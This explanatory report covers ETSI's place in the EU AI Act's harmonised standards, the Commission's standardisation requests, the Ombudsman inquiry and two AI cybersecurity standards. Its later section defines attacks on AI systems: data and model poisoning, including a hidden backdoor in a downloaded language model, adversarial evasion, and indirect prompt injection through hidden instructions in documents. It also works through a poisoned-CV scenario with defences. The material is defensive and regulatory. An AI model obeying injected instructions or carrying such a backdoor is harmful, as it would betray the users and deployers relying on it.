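# ETSI's role in the harmonised standards for the EU AI Act

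## How a harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. Its most demanding rules concern high-risk AI systems. These include systems for recruitment, credit scoring and biometric identification, and AI safety components in products such as medical devices. The Act describes in broad terms what such systems must achieve and relies on European standards for the technical detail. The European Commission has asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write those standards. It did not ask ETSI, the third body that EU law recognises, although ETSI has published its own standard on AI security.

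Under the Act, a standard that the Commission has requested and later cited in the Official Journal of the EU gives providers a legal advantage called the presumption of conformity. Providers are the companies and public bodies that develop AI systems and put them on the market. Standards produced by other routes do not carry the same legal weight.

### The requirements and the standards bodies

Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act sets out the requirements for the system itself. Article 17, in Section 3, adds an obligation concerning the provider's organisation.

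| Article | Subject | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management | Identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life |
| 10 | Data governance | Use training, validation and testing data that meet quality criteria, and check them for bias |
| 11 | Technical documentation | Keep documents from which authorities can assess compliance |
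| 12 | Record-keeping | Build in automatic logging of events |
| 13 | Transparency | Give deployers (the organisations using the system) the information they need to use it properly |
| 14 | Human oversight | Design the system so that people can monitor and override it |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | Reach an appropriate level of each and keep it |
| 17 | Quality management | Run documented procedures for compliance, from design to monitoring after sale |

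*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended several of these articles in July 2026. It moved the rule on using sensitive personal data to detect bias from Article 10 to a new Article 4a, and its changes to Articles 11 and 17 mostly ease the burden on smaller companies. It also postponed the requirements, which now apply from December 2027 or August 2028 depending on the type of system.

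The Act's articles are broadly worded. Article 15, for example, requires accuracy to be "appropriate" but does not specify which metric to use or how to measure it. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, says a standard should add criteria for choosing metrics and thresholds, and methods for measuring and reporting the results. The Centre does not expect a standard to fix a threshold for every kind of system.

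CEN is the European Committee for Standardisation, CENELEC is its counterpart for electrical engineering, and ETSI is the European Telecommunications Standards Institute. The members of CEN and CENELEC are national standards bodies, whereas companies, universities and public authorities join ETSI directly.

### From request to citation

*Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* sets out the procedure. The Commission starts it with a standardisation request, a formal decision that names one or more of the three organisations, sets a deadline and specifies what the standards must contain. Before adopting the request, the Commission consults the organisations and stakeholder groups and submits the draft to a committee of Member State representatives.

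An organisation that receives a request has one month to accept or refuse it, and a refusal ends the process, at least for that organisation. Since a 2022 amendment, only representatives of national standardisation bodies may make this decision and the later ones on opening new work items and adopting the finished standards. The rule changes little for CEN and CENELEC, but in ETSI it takes these decisions away from the companies that are full members.

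After acceptance, a technical committee drafts the text. For AI this is JTC 21, which CEN and CENELEC set up jointly in June 2021. Experts join it through their national bodies. According to the European Commission's FAQ on AI standards, several EU officials attend its meetings as "European Counsellors". They check for departures from the Act while the text is still easy to change, but they do not write it. ETSI can comment on the drafts even without a standardisation request of its own. Article 4 of the 2012 regulation entitles each European standardisation organisation to obtain the others' drafts, and the drafting organisation must answer its comments within three months and take due account of them.

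When a draft is mature, CEN and CENELEC open a public enquiry. National bodies gather comments in their own countries and vote on the draft. The committee then works through the comments, and a formal vote on the revised text normally follows. If the text fails, the committee may rework it or abandon it. Approved texts become European Standards, with the prefix EN. If a European Standard is harmonised, national bodies must withdraw any national standards that conflict with it.

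A standard that wins every vote among the national bodies can still fail the checks that follow adoption. The Commission, together with the standards organisation, checks whether the document answers the request. The Commission must also be satisfied that the standard meets the legal requirements it aims to cover. It currently uses outside assessors, called HAS (harmonised standards) consultants, for part of this work. The consumer organisation ANEC wants a permanent, multidisciplinary structure inside the Commission to replace them.

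If the assessment is favourable, the Commission cites the standard by publishing its reference in the Official Journal. It can also cite a standard with a restriction, which leaves part of the standard without legal effect. A Member State or the European Parliament may formally object, before or after citation, if it considers that the standard does not entirely satisfy the requirements. The Commission then decides whether to publish, restrict or withdraw the reference.

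These rules may change, because in October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation to replace the 2012 one (Adach, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, 2026). The proposal aims to cut the average time for making a standard from six years to four (The Brussels Times, *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, 2026). It would also allow interim outputs to support conformity and let other standards developers contribute. Those two changes could weaken the distinction between cited standards and everything else, but for now the 2012 regulation applies.

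### What Article 40 grants

Under Article 40(1), authorities must presume that a high-risk AI system meets the requirements of Section 2 if it conforms to a cited harmonised standard, or to the cited parts of one. The presumption applies only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements or obligations". Conformity with a standard on logging therefore gives a presumption of conformity with Article 12, but not with the requirements on human oversight or cybersecurity. Article 40(1) also provides for standards on general-purpose AI models, but the Commission's current request does not cover them.

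The presumption is rebuttable, so a cited standard does not protect a system that demonstrably fails the legal requirement. According to the European Commission, the presumption shifts the burden of proof, so a public authority that doubts the system has to show that it does not conform. Without the presumption, the provider has to show that the system conforms.

Read literally, Article 40(1) seems to mean that a cited quality management standard gives no presumption of conformity with Article 17. It attaches the presumption only to Section 2, and the quality management obligation is in Section 3. Yet the Commission has requested a standard for Article 17. The Digital Omnibus also left paragraph 1 unchanged but added a subparagraph to Article 40(2) that refers to "presumption of conformity" with the requirements or obligations of both sections. The quality management standard could still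 give a presumption for Article 11, because the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to cover technical documentation mainly in that standard.

The new subparagraph is also meant to help manufacturers who must comply with both the AI Act and older product legislation. It obliges the Commission to request deliverables for such joint compliance from "the European standardisation organisations", without naming any of the three. The Commission could address such a request to ETSI.

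Use of a harmonised standard is voluntary, since the 2012 regulation defines every standard as a specification "with which compliance is not compulsory". But Gornet and Maxwell (2024) argue in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* that manufacturers in practice find it difficult, if not impossible, to prove conformity by other means, because doing so costs more and takes longer. The EU's Court of Justice held in *James Elliott* (2016) that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024) that an overriding public interest justifies their disclosure.

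Gornet and Maxwell also object, more basically, that a technical standard cannot certify respect for fundamental rights, because violations depend on context and a judge has to determine them. This objection is stronger for risk management and data bias than for cybersecurity, the field in which ETSI is most active, because cybersecurity requirements resemble those of ordinary product safety.

### How Annex ZA limits the presumption

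The presumption applies only to what a harmonised standard covers, so each standard needs an annex at the back stating its coverage. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) calls this Annex Z. Published standards usually label it Annex ZA, and use ZB and further letters for additional laws.

The annex links clauses of the standard to provisions of the Act. In a standard on record-keeping, for example, the annex might match Article 12(2), which lists the purposes that logging must serve, with the clause on which events to log. If the standard omits a relevant requirement or covers it only partly, the annex has to list the gap. The standard must also separate the clauses necessary for legal compliance from those that are merely useful. If one of its definitions differs from the Act's, the annex must state that the Act's definition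 prevails.

Under the request, a standard may not claim to cover legal requirements through a clause that only refers to another standard and contains no specifications of its own. JTC 21 therefore could not give an ETSI standard legal effect under the Act simply by citing it. The substance of ETSI's work would have to appear in the text of the JTC 21 standard to come within the presumption of conformity.

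### European Standards without a citation

A European Standard gives a presumption of conformity under Article 40 only if it was adopted at the Commission's request and its reference has been cited in the Official Journal. The 2012 regulation defines a European Standard as any standard adopted by a European standardisation organisation. A harmonised standard is one adopted at the Commission's request to apply EU harmonisation legislation. Two standards on the same subject can therefore both have the prefix EN when only one of them gives the presumption.

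A European Standard that ETSI adopts on its own initiative gives no presumption of conformity under the AI Act. One example is EN 304 223, ETSI's standard on baseline cybersecurity for AI models and systems, which it announced in January 2026. The Commission cannot change this by citing the standard afterwards, because Article 40 refers to harmonised standards, and a standard the Commission did not request is not one. A JTC 21 standard that has passed its final vote but still awaits the Commission's assessment also gives no presumption, although it can gain one later.

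The Joint Research Centre points out that documents containing only guidance and recommendations cannot give a presumption of conformity, because no one can verify that a system conforms to advice.

A standard not cited in the Official Journal can still be useful. A provider may follow it, record in the technical documentation how it did so, and argue that the result meets the Act. The authority may find the argument convincing, but it has no duty to presume conformity.

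### Complying without a cited standard

If no cited standard exists, or a provider prefers not to use one, the provider chooses its own technical solutions and has to show, article by article, that they meet the Act's requirements. It can draw on international standards, ETSI publications or in-house methods.

Article 41, which the Digital Omnibus did not amend, gives the Commission a fallback. It may adopt common specifications, technical rules in the form of an implementing act, if two conditions hold. First, the Commission must have requested a harmonised standard and met with one of four failures:

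- no organisation accepted the request;
- the standards did not arrive by the deadline;
- they insufficiently address fundamental rights concerns;
- they do not comply with the request.

Second, the Official Journal must contain no reference to a harmonised standard covering the requirements, and the Commission must not expect to publish such a reference within a reasonable period. A recital of the Act (reproduced in Springlex, 2024) adds that the Commission should consider whether technical complexity caused a delay before it uses this instrument.

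Common specifications give the same presumption as a cited standard, but under Article 41(5), a provider that does not follow them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. Article 40 contains no such duty for harmonised standards. Once the Commission cites a standard, it must repeal any common specifications that cover the same requirements.

Article 42 provides other routes to a presumption of conformity. Under its second paragraph, a system with a certificate or statement of conformity from an EU cybersecurity scheme is presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, as far as the certificate or statement covers them. The scheme must fall under Regulation (EU) 2019/881, the Cybersecurity Act, and its reference must appear in the Official Journal. This presumption does not depend on CEN or CENELEC completing any standards. The schemes' evaluations refer to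 technical standards that need not be harmonised, so an ETSI standard could in principle contribute indirectly to the presumption. A third paragraph, added in 2026, makes a similar link to the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products.

### Biometric systems and the notified body

For most high-risk uses, a cited standard makes it easier for a provider to show that its system conforms but does not change who assesses the system. Article 43 sets the assessment procedure, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up version of the Act, shows that the 2026 reform did not change its rules for the uses listed in Annex III. For the uses in points 2 to 8 of that annex, which include employment, education and credit, providers assess their own systems under internal control, whether or not cited standards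 exist.

The rules differ for point 1, which covers remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition. A provider that has applied cited harmonised standards or common specifications may choose between internal control and assessment by a notified body, an outside assessor that a Member State has designated. If neither standards nor specifications are available, or the provider has applied a standard only in part, it must use a notified body. If the Commission cited the standard with a restriction, a notified body must assess the restricted part. For systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use, the market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

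On the natural reading, the provider needs cited standards or common specifications for all the requirements of Section 2. A single gap, for instance in cybersecurity, would then require the outside assessor, and applying ETSI's standard would not fill that gap.

A similar rule applies to AI in products under Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices and toys. Some of the laws covering these products let a manufacturer avoid third-party assessment if it has applied harmonised standards. Article 43(3), which the Digital Omnibus rewrote, keeps that option only for manufacturers that have also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the requirements of Section 2.

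## What the Commission requested and how ETSI takes part

The Commission at first planned to give ETSI a full part in the work. In spring 2022 it sent its draft AI standardisation request to all three European standardisation organisations. In *Standardization request in support of safe & trustworthy artificial intelligence*, Frost (2022) reported on 1 June that ETSI, like CEN and CENELEC, considered the work to be within its competence. Lindsay Frost chaired ETSI's coordination group on AI, which was to collect comments on the draft. ETSI's technical committees would then do the technical work.

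By December the Commission had changed its plan. Its *Draft standardisation request to the European Standardisation Organisations* (2022), dated 5 December, addressed only CEN and CENELEC, despite its title. In it, the Commission told them to consult ETSI, which it said "possesses specific expertise on certain matters, such as security".

### From M/593 to M/613

The final decision of 22 May 2023, C(2023)3215, kept the same two addressees. Standards bodies call it M/593, its mandate number, and the entry *M/593* in iTeh's commercial standards catalogue links the two references. Because the AI Act was still under negotiation, the Commission asked for European Standards in support of "Union policy on artificial intelligence" and planned to ask for harmonised standards once the Act was law.

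The European Commission repealed and replaced M/593 on 23 June 2025 with decision C(2025)3871, or M/613. It explained in the recitals that the changes had become too extensive for an amendment and that a new text would be clearer. Many people nevertheless call M/613 an amendment. iTeh's *M/613* gives its title as "Artificial Intelligence_Amd 1 to M/593", and the Commission itself had first prepared an amendment, the *Draft standardisation request amending implementing decision C(2023)3215* (2025).

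Little changed in substance for the people drafting the standards. The Commission kept the scope and the list of deliverables, aligned the detailed requirements with the final text of the Act, and set new deadlines. The important legal difference is that the Commission has now asked CEN and CENELEC for harmonised standards, the only kind that can give a presumption of conformity after citation.

The list covers ten areas, the same ten as in the December 2022 draft:

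| Area | Subject | Provision of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Risk management systems | Article 9 |
| 2 | Governance and quality of datasets | Article 10 |
| 3 | Record-keeping through logging | Article 12 |
| 4 | Transparency and information for users | Article 13 |
| 5 | Human oversight | Article 14 |
| 6 | Accuracy | Article 15(3) |
| 7 | Robustness | Article 15(4) |
| 8 | Cybersecurity | Article 15(5) |
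| 9 | Quality management, including post-market monitoring | Article 17 |
| 10 | Conformity assessment | Article 43 |

The Commission wants harmonised standards in the first nine areas, with other deliverables added if necessary. In the tenth, it will accept either harmonised standards or other deliverables. It also wants the results to form one coherent system, so cybersecurity is the subject of area 8 and also an aspect of the other nine.

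### Why the Commission left ETSI out

The Commission gave no reason in the recitals of the December 2022 draft. According to ActuIA, a French trade publication on AI, the Commission had criticised ETSI for letting non-European players influence it and for being slow to reform its governance. Parts of the draft reflect a similar concern. The Commission listed the EU's digital sovereignty among its policy objectives and told CEN and CENELEC to report any "undue interference" that threatened those objectives.

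ETSI was more exposed to this criticism than the other two because companies can join it directly. Delegates to its committees normally represent their member organisations, not their countries (ETSI, 2025, TR 104 065), so a company with headquarters outside Europe can have a direct say.

In February 2022 the Commission had already asked Parliament and the Council to let only national delegates from EU and EEA countries make decisions on its standardisation requests. ActuIA quotes the Commission as wanting to avoid undue influence from outside these countries on standards in key areas such as cybersecurity. The proposal became the 2022 amendment to Regulation 1025/2012.

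Timing was the best argument ETSI's supporters had. When the December draft appeared, Parliament had adopted the amendment and only the Council still had to approve it. Bitkom (2022), the German digital industry association, wrote that the amendment would settle the Commission's concerns and that ETSI had the necessary changes ready. ETSI had worked on them with the national bodies, presented them to its General Assembly in November, and planned a vote for the end of March 2023. As a compromise, Bitkom proposed that the Commission could address the request to ETSI on condition that ETSI changed its procedures in time.

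Bitkom also argued that the exclusion would shut out the whole telecommunications sector, whose experts work in ETSI and already use AI to balance traffic in 5G networks. If they had to move to other organisations, the cost would fall hardest on small companies. And a standard could hardly be "market-driven", as the 2012 regulation requires, if ETSI took no part, since it has a whole sector's expertise.

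Most of the high-risk uses in the Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring and biometric identification, have little to do with running networks, which weakens the argument about telecommunications. ETSI's knowledge of security is more relevant, and the Commission had acknowledged it in the draft.

Bitkom replied that ETSI was reforming its voting rights and that its committees usually decide by consensus anyway. ETSI gives a similar account in TR 104 065, except that national bodies vote on European Standards. But consensus does not fully answer the Commission's concern, because a company that takes part in the discussion can shape or delay a text without voting.

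The Commission did not take up the compromise. It adopted M/593 in May 2023, about two months after ETSI had planned to vote, and still left ETSI out of the request. ETSI did change its internal rules, the ETSI Directives. TR 104 065 mentions recent updates to them on voting and participation in work for an EU standardisation request.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 3.2.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which concerns the Cyber Resilience Act, names CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. The Commission was therefore willing to give ETSI a formal role in cybersecurity standards for EU law. Less than five months later, it replaced the AI request and again addressed only CEN and CENELEC. The new AI request's recitals contain no criticism of ETSI. They describe the request as a "continuation of the work started" under the old one, which CEN and CENELEC had accepted and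 which was already behind schedule. Continuity therefore seems a more likely reason than distrust for excluding ETSI again, although the Commission has not said so.

### What CEN and CENELEC owe ETSI

The 2025 decision does give ETSI's work a place, but on different terms from those of the December 2022 draft.

| | Draft of December 2022 | Decision of June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty of CEN and CENELEC | Consult ETSI while preparing the work programme and explore how it could contribute | Take ETSI's work into account "where appropriate" and "endeavour" to establish cooperation |
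| Subjects | Cybersecurity standards, security aspects of the other standards, and sector-specific specifications | The same subjects, plus testing and validation procedures for high-risk systems |
| If the organisations cannot agree | Give the reasons in the work programme | No express duty to give reasons |
| Reporting to the Commission | Describe ETSI's contribution, every six months | Describe how they took ETSI's work into account, every three months |

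The 2025 decision covers more subjects than the draft but has fewer procedural requirements. The draft required CEN and CENELEC to approach ETSI at a fixed point, and required a written explanation if no agreement was reached. The 2025 decision only requires them to try. The duty to explain was dropped in either the 2023 decision or the 2025 decision that replaced it.

The wording also changed from a "contribution" from ETSI in the draft to "work produced by" ETSI in 2025. CEN and CENELEC can take a published document into account without consulting ETSI. They could read it, find that it does not fit the Act, and say so in their next report.

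The 2025 wording is stronger in one respect. The draft attached its duty to the work programme, a planning document, whereas the 2025 decision makes it one of the requirements that the standards themselves must meet. The Commission checks finished standards against those requirements, so in principle it could object to a cybersecurity standard whose drafters had ignored relevant ETSI work. The words "where appropriate" would make that objection hard to sustain, and nothing in the decision lets ETSI insist on it. Even the draft left full responsibility for the standards with CEN and CENELEC.

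### Cooperation under the mode 4 agreement

ETSI and JTC 21 work together through what ETSI calls a "mode-4 agreement". According to TR 104 065, it allows each to nominate experts to attend the other's related meetings. JTC 21's Working Group 5 handles cybersecurity and is drafting prEN 18282, so ETSI's security experts would have most to offer there.

An expert who attends can point out a problem long before the public enquiry, while the text is still easy to change. But ETSI describes only a right to attend and mentions no vote or share in the drafting. An ETSI member company that wants more influence has to send its experts to JTC 21 through a national standards body.

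ETSI has not tried to answer the request on its own. TR 104 065, published in May 2025, compares the AI Act with ETSI's work article by article. In it, ETSI states that its technical committee on Securing Artificial Intelligence (TC SAI) had not opened any work items specifically to address the standardisation request. The report was the only item the committee had opened in response to the Act. ETSI presents the rest of its AI work as overlapping with the Act and consistent with JTC 21's programme.

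The overlap covers each of the subjects in the ETSI clause:

- **Cybersecurity:** TC SAI has published reports on ways to mitigate attacks on AI and on the security of the data supply chain, as well as the baseline requirements that preceded EN 304 223.
- **Sector-specific specifications:** other ETSI groups work on automated network management and on AI in vehicles and traffic control.
- **Testing:** TC SAI has a report on security testing of AI, and a separate ETSI committee, TC MTS, studies how to test AI systems more generally.

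JTC 21 cannot adopt most of this material as it stands, because ETSI wrote it for other purposes. For example, ETSI's transparency specification, TS 104 224, warns that logging every decision in detail could overload a fast system, and recommends making sure that the reasons for decisions are clear. A provider that followed this advice without checking Article 12 could log too little, even though the advice may be sensible engineering.

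ETSI hopes that JTC 21 will refer to its documents. It argues that the cooperation, and the fact that ETSI standards are free to download, "should not inhibit their citation" in JTC 21's texts. But JTC 21 would have to write ETSI's specifications into its own standard to give them legal effect under the Act, because a reference alone would not do so.

There is little public evidence that this has happened. ETSI describes the mode 4 agreement without naming any expert who attended, any meeting or any passage that JTC 21 adopted. The best place to look would be the reports that CEN and CENELEC must send the Commission every three months, which should describe how they used ETSI's work.

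### The Ombudsman's inquiry

The same lack of information about who contributes what led to a complaint against the Commission. Civil society groups had raised the issue early. In *ICCL recommendations in European Commission’s AI standardisation request*, Shrishak (2023) of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties welcomed the statement in M/593 that the public interest should play a prominent role, but found it unclear how the Commission would check this when some participants had commercial interests.

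In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns on corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in the EU institutions. It objected that nobody outside JTC 21 could find out who its members were or whom they represented, or read its minutes. It also argued that large technology companies dominated the work. It proposed rules like those for the Commission's expert groups, including disclosure of consultants' clients.

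European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025 (*How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). She noted that the Commission had denied responsibility for the content of the standards and for how the organisations produced them. She found this hard to reconcile with recent case law, in which the Court of Justice expects the Commission to monitor the development of harmonised standards in detail.

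In its February 2026 reply, the European Commission accepted the duty to monitor but maintained that the standards organisations are responsible for the technical content. Seven Commission officials were registered as observers in JTC 21. Five came from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act, and the other two, including one from the cybersecurity policy unit, were less active. The Commission also said its own staff would assess the finished AI standards, using the checklist written for HAS consultants.

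The Commission conceded less on transparency. Under the code of conduct of CEN and CENELEC, participants may not reveal other attendees' identities or employers without consent, and working documents should stay within the organisations. The Commission said it had no record of the experts' employers because the online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. It argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited, so the Court's ruling on public access does not cover drafts, minutes or agendas. It also argued that disclosing such material would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

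This reply is hard to reconcile with the reported reasons for excluding ETSI. The Commission had worried about the influence of non-European companies in ETSI, yet it could not tell from its own records how many such companies had experts in JTC 21. One defence is that national bodies control the votes in CEN and CENELEC, whoever drafts the text. National voting protects the final decision, but it reveals little about who shaped the draft.

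On the balance of interests, the Commission cited a March 2025 questionnaire showing that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. This figure does not settle the dispute, because "independents" may include consultants, and the complainant wanted to know who their clients were. The Commission also pointed out that trade unions, consumers and small businesses all have representatives in JTC 21. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, leads the working group on risk management and quality management.

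In April 2026, the European Ombudsman wrote in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that the reply had clarified the Commission's role but left important questions about transparency unanswered. She noted that the Court had ruled on access to finished standards but had not decided whether the public interest also requires access to minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to find out what legal means the Commission had to demand more openness.

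Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 and published the outcome two days later as *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The European Ombudsman's case summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), records no maladministration. Anjinho found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that it meaningfully reviews their standards before approval, and that it was working to involve more of civil society. She still encouraged it to use the means it has to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. These are addressed to the Commission, so the confidentiality rules of CEN and CENELEC stay in force unless the two organisations change them.

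## The cybersecurity standards of JTC 21 and ETSI

JTC 21 and ETSI have each written a standard on AI cybersecurity. JTC 21's draft, prEN 18282, closely follows Article 15(5) of the AI Act. ETSI's EN 304 223, which was developed from a British code of practice, sets a baseline for AI security in general.

### What Article 15(5) requires

A high-risk AI system must be resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. The provider's technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, the solutions for AI-specific vulnerabilities must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for five problems.

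The Act explains these problems in at most a few words. The May 2026 draft of prEN 18282, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), defines them more fully. The hypothetical examples below concern software that screens job applications.

| Problem | Meaning in prEN 18282 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | An attacker manipulates the data used to train a model, which changes the system's behaviour | Fake CVs teach the model to favour a certain phrase |
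| Model poisoning | An attacker tampers with the model itself, its training process or a pre-trained component | A language model downloaded from a public site has a hidden backdoor |
| Adversarial examples or model evasion | An attacker uses a crafted input, often only slightly altered, to make the model err | An applicant adds invisible keywords to a CV to raise its score |
| Confidentiality attacks | An attacker extracts or infers protected information about the training data, the model or its instructions | Repeated queries reveal whether a certain person's CV was in the training data |
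| Model flaws | The model's design, configuration or implementation has a weakness that someone can exploit | The model scores very long CVs wrongly, and applicants find out |

The draft's definition of data poisoning includes tampering with data that the system uses or retrieves in operation, whereas Article 15(5) of the Act mentions only the training data set. The draft also defines prompt injection, which the article does not name. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page, and a language model follows them when it processes the text.

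### The steps in prEN 18282

According to BSI, the British standards body, the proposal for JTC 21's standard prEN 18282 was based on the cybersecurity item of the draft standardisation request and on the AI Act as it stood in March 2024. The standard's scope repeats much of Article 15(5) of the Act almost word for word.

The provider starts with the system's operational context, the assets that need protection, and the conditions in which the system will run. A binding annex covers AI-specific assets. The provider then identifies the system's vulnerabilities and the threats that could exploit them, and links both to protective measures.

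Next, the provider determines which risks are relevant. The draft defines a cybersecurity risk as a combination of the size of the possible loss or disruption and the probability of the incident that would cause it. The provider can feed the results into the risk management system that Article 9 of the Act already requires and does not need a separate one.

The clause on measures is the longest part of the draft. It deals with each of the five problems under the same five headings, taken from the Act: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. That makes 25 subclauses, plus one on threats to generative AI. "Control" here means limiting the consequences of an attack over time so that the system can keep running at an acceptable level of risk.

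The draft then covers testing, with separate subclauses on resistance to poisoning, adversarial attacks, confidentiality, exploitation of the model or algorithm, and red-team tests, in which testers play the attacker. It also covers which points in the life cycle trigger a test, how much the attacker is assumed to know, and the acceptance criteria. These criteria matter most to a regulator because a test proves little unless it defines what counts as a pass.

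Finally, the provider documents the circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats, risks, measures and tests, and writes the security part of the instructions for use. If the documentation is complete, an assessor can trace each measure to the threat it addresses.

### What prEN 18282 leaves out

prEN 18282 covers only security problems specific to AI. Conventional cybersecurity, such as protecting servers and managing passwords, remains necessary but is outside its scope. The general duty of resilience in Article 15(5) applies to any vulnerability of the system, and under recital 76 of the EU AI Act, providers should also take the underlying ICT infrastructure into account as appropriate. Even once cited in the Official Journal, prEN 18282 would therefore probably give a presumption of conformity with only part of the cybersecurity requirement, and its Annex ZA will have to show how large that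 part is.

If a technique is not reasonably attainable for a particular system, the draft also lets the provider use an alternative measure and justify it in the technical documentation. This is sensible while defences are immature, but it makes conformity harder to verify, because an assessor has to judge the justification as well as check the measure. The draft also states that it does not guarantee protection against all possible attacks.

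The draft has no normative references, which are documents that a user must follow to conform, so it makes no ETSI document binding. An informative annex covers related standards, but a provider can ignore it and still conform. JTC 21 adapted the draft's definitions of data poisoning and model theft from ISO/IEC 27090, a draft international standard.

All of this describes an enquiry draft, and JTC 21 may still change it in response to comments.

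### EN 304 223 and its supporting documents

ETSI developed its standard from the UK's Code of Practice for AI cybersecurity, after a public consultation. It first published the text in April 2025 as a technical specification, TS 104 223, and then put it through the national vote needed for a European Standard. The result is *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), or EN 304 223. Its definition of end-users still refers to the UK code as "the voluntary Code".

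The current version, V2.1.1, has 13 principles in five lifecycle phases. They contain 72 numbered provisions, including sub-provisions.

| Phase | Principles | Provisions | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 1–4 | 26 | Staff training, security by design, threat analysis, human oversight |
| Secure development | 5–9 | 31 | Assets, infrastructure, supply chain, documentation, testing |
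| Secure deployment | 10 | 5 | Information and support for end-users |
| Secure maintenance | 11–12 | 8 | Updates and monitoring |
| Secure end of life | 13 | 2 | Disposal of data and models |

Forty-nine of the provisions contain at least one requirement, which ETSI marks with "shall". The other 23, nearly a third of the total, contain only recommendations, marked with "should", so they could not support a presumption of conformity even if the Commission had requested the standard.

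ETSI addresses the standard mainly to developers, to system operators who deploy or maintain AI, and to data custodians who control the data. It notes that, under the AI Act, a developer can be a provider, and an operator can be a deployer, or a provider if it changes the system. Most provisions name the group that must act. This is useful in a supply chain with several companies, but a provider may then depend on its customers to carry out part of the standard.

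Two documents support EN 304 223. The guide TR 104 128 explains the AI lifecycle and gives examples of implementation, and TS 104 216 explains how to evaluate a system against the provisions. When it announced the standard, ETSI (2026) also promised a report, TR 104 159, that would apply the principles to generative AI, including deepfakes and disinformation.

The Commission did not request EN 304 223, so the standard gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. Its entry in the Estonian standards body's catalogue lists "None" under directives or regulations. The change from a technical specification to a European Standard did require national bodies to adopt the text and withdraw any conflicting national standards.

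### ETSI's own mapping to Article 15

In TR 104 065, ETSI claimed that its work "may" meet Article 15. Besides its mitigation reports and the baseline requirements, it pointed to its work on the role of hardware and on the security of AI computing platforms. It linked seven of the 13 principles to the article, using the text of TS 104 223:

- principle 2, on designing for security;
- principles 6 to 9, on infrastructure, the supply chain, documentation and testing;
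- principle 12, on monitoring;
- principle 13, on disposal.

ETSI described principle 2 as much more detailed than the Act in what it demands of developers and operators.

The mapping links whole principles to whole articles, so it does not separate cybersecurity from the accuracy and robustness requirements in Article 15. It links Principle 3, under which ETSI discusses threat modelling for data poisoning, mainly to Article 9 rather than Article 15. ETSI could offer only an "initial requirement" for metrics of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, in its transparency specification. It also warned that conforming to a mapped document does not give complete assurance of conformance with the Act. The report is a useful index to ETSI's publications, but it is not detailed enough for an Annex ZA.

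### The two standards compared

| | prEN 18282 | EN 304 223 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI-specific security of high-risk systems; usable for other systems too | Baseline security of AI models and systems meant for deployment, including some conventional measures |
| Main addressees | Providers of high-risk systems | Developers, system operators and data custodians |
| Detail | Separate measures for each of the five problems, in a draft of more than 50 pages | 72 mostly short provisions, in a document of 16 pages |
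| Testability | Specific tests and acceptance criteria | A general duty to test, with evaluation guidance in TS 104 216 |
| Legal effect | None yet; a presumption for the parts covered if the Commission cites it | No presumption under the AI Act |

The addressees differ less than they appear to, because one company can hold several of ETSI's roles. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the German standards body's project page for prEN 18282, says the draft standard is primarily for organisations in any sector that place high-risk systems on the market or put them into service.

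The two differ more clearly in testability. JTC 21 aims to provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution achieves its security goal. Some of ETSI's provisions are easy to check, such as the one on publishing a vulnerability disclosure policy. Others leave the threshold open. For instance, ETSI requires developers and operators to ensure that AI systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks", but the provision does not specify which attacks or how strong.

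EN 304 223 covers access control, separate development environments and incident plans, which prEN 18282 leaves to other documents. A provider that used only prEN 18282 would need another source for these.

### Poisoned data in a CV-screening system

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applications, a high-risk use under the Act. It trains its model on CVs from public websites and on its customers' past hiring decisions, and retrains it every few months. A firm that coaches applicants posts several thousand fake CVs online. Each describes a successful career and contains the same unusual phrase. The model learns to associate the phrase with good candidates, and the firm tells its clients to include it in their CVs.

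Under prEN 18282, the provider would record that it collects data from sites where anyone can post and that it retrains regularly. It would list the training data as an asset, the open sources as a vulnerability and planted CVs as a threat. After assessing the risk, it would choose measures under each of the five headings. It might, for example:

- limit how many CVs it accepts from one source (prevent);
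- search for phrases that correlate suspiciously well with success (detect);
- suspend retraining and return to an earlier model (respond);
- delete the fake CVs and train again (resolve);
- have recruiters review rankings that the phrase may have affected (control).

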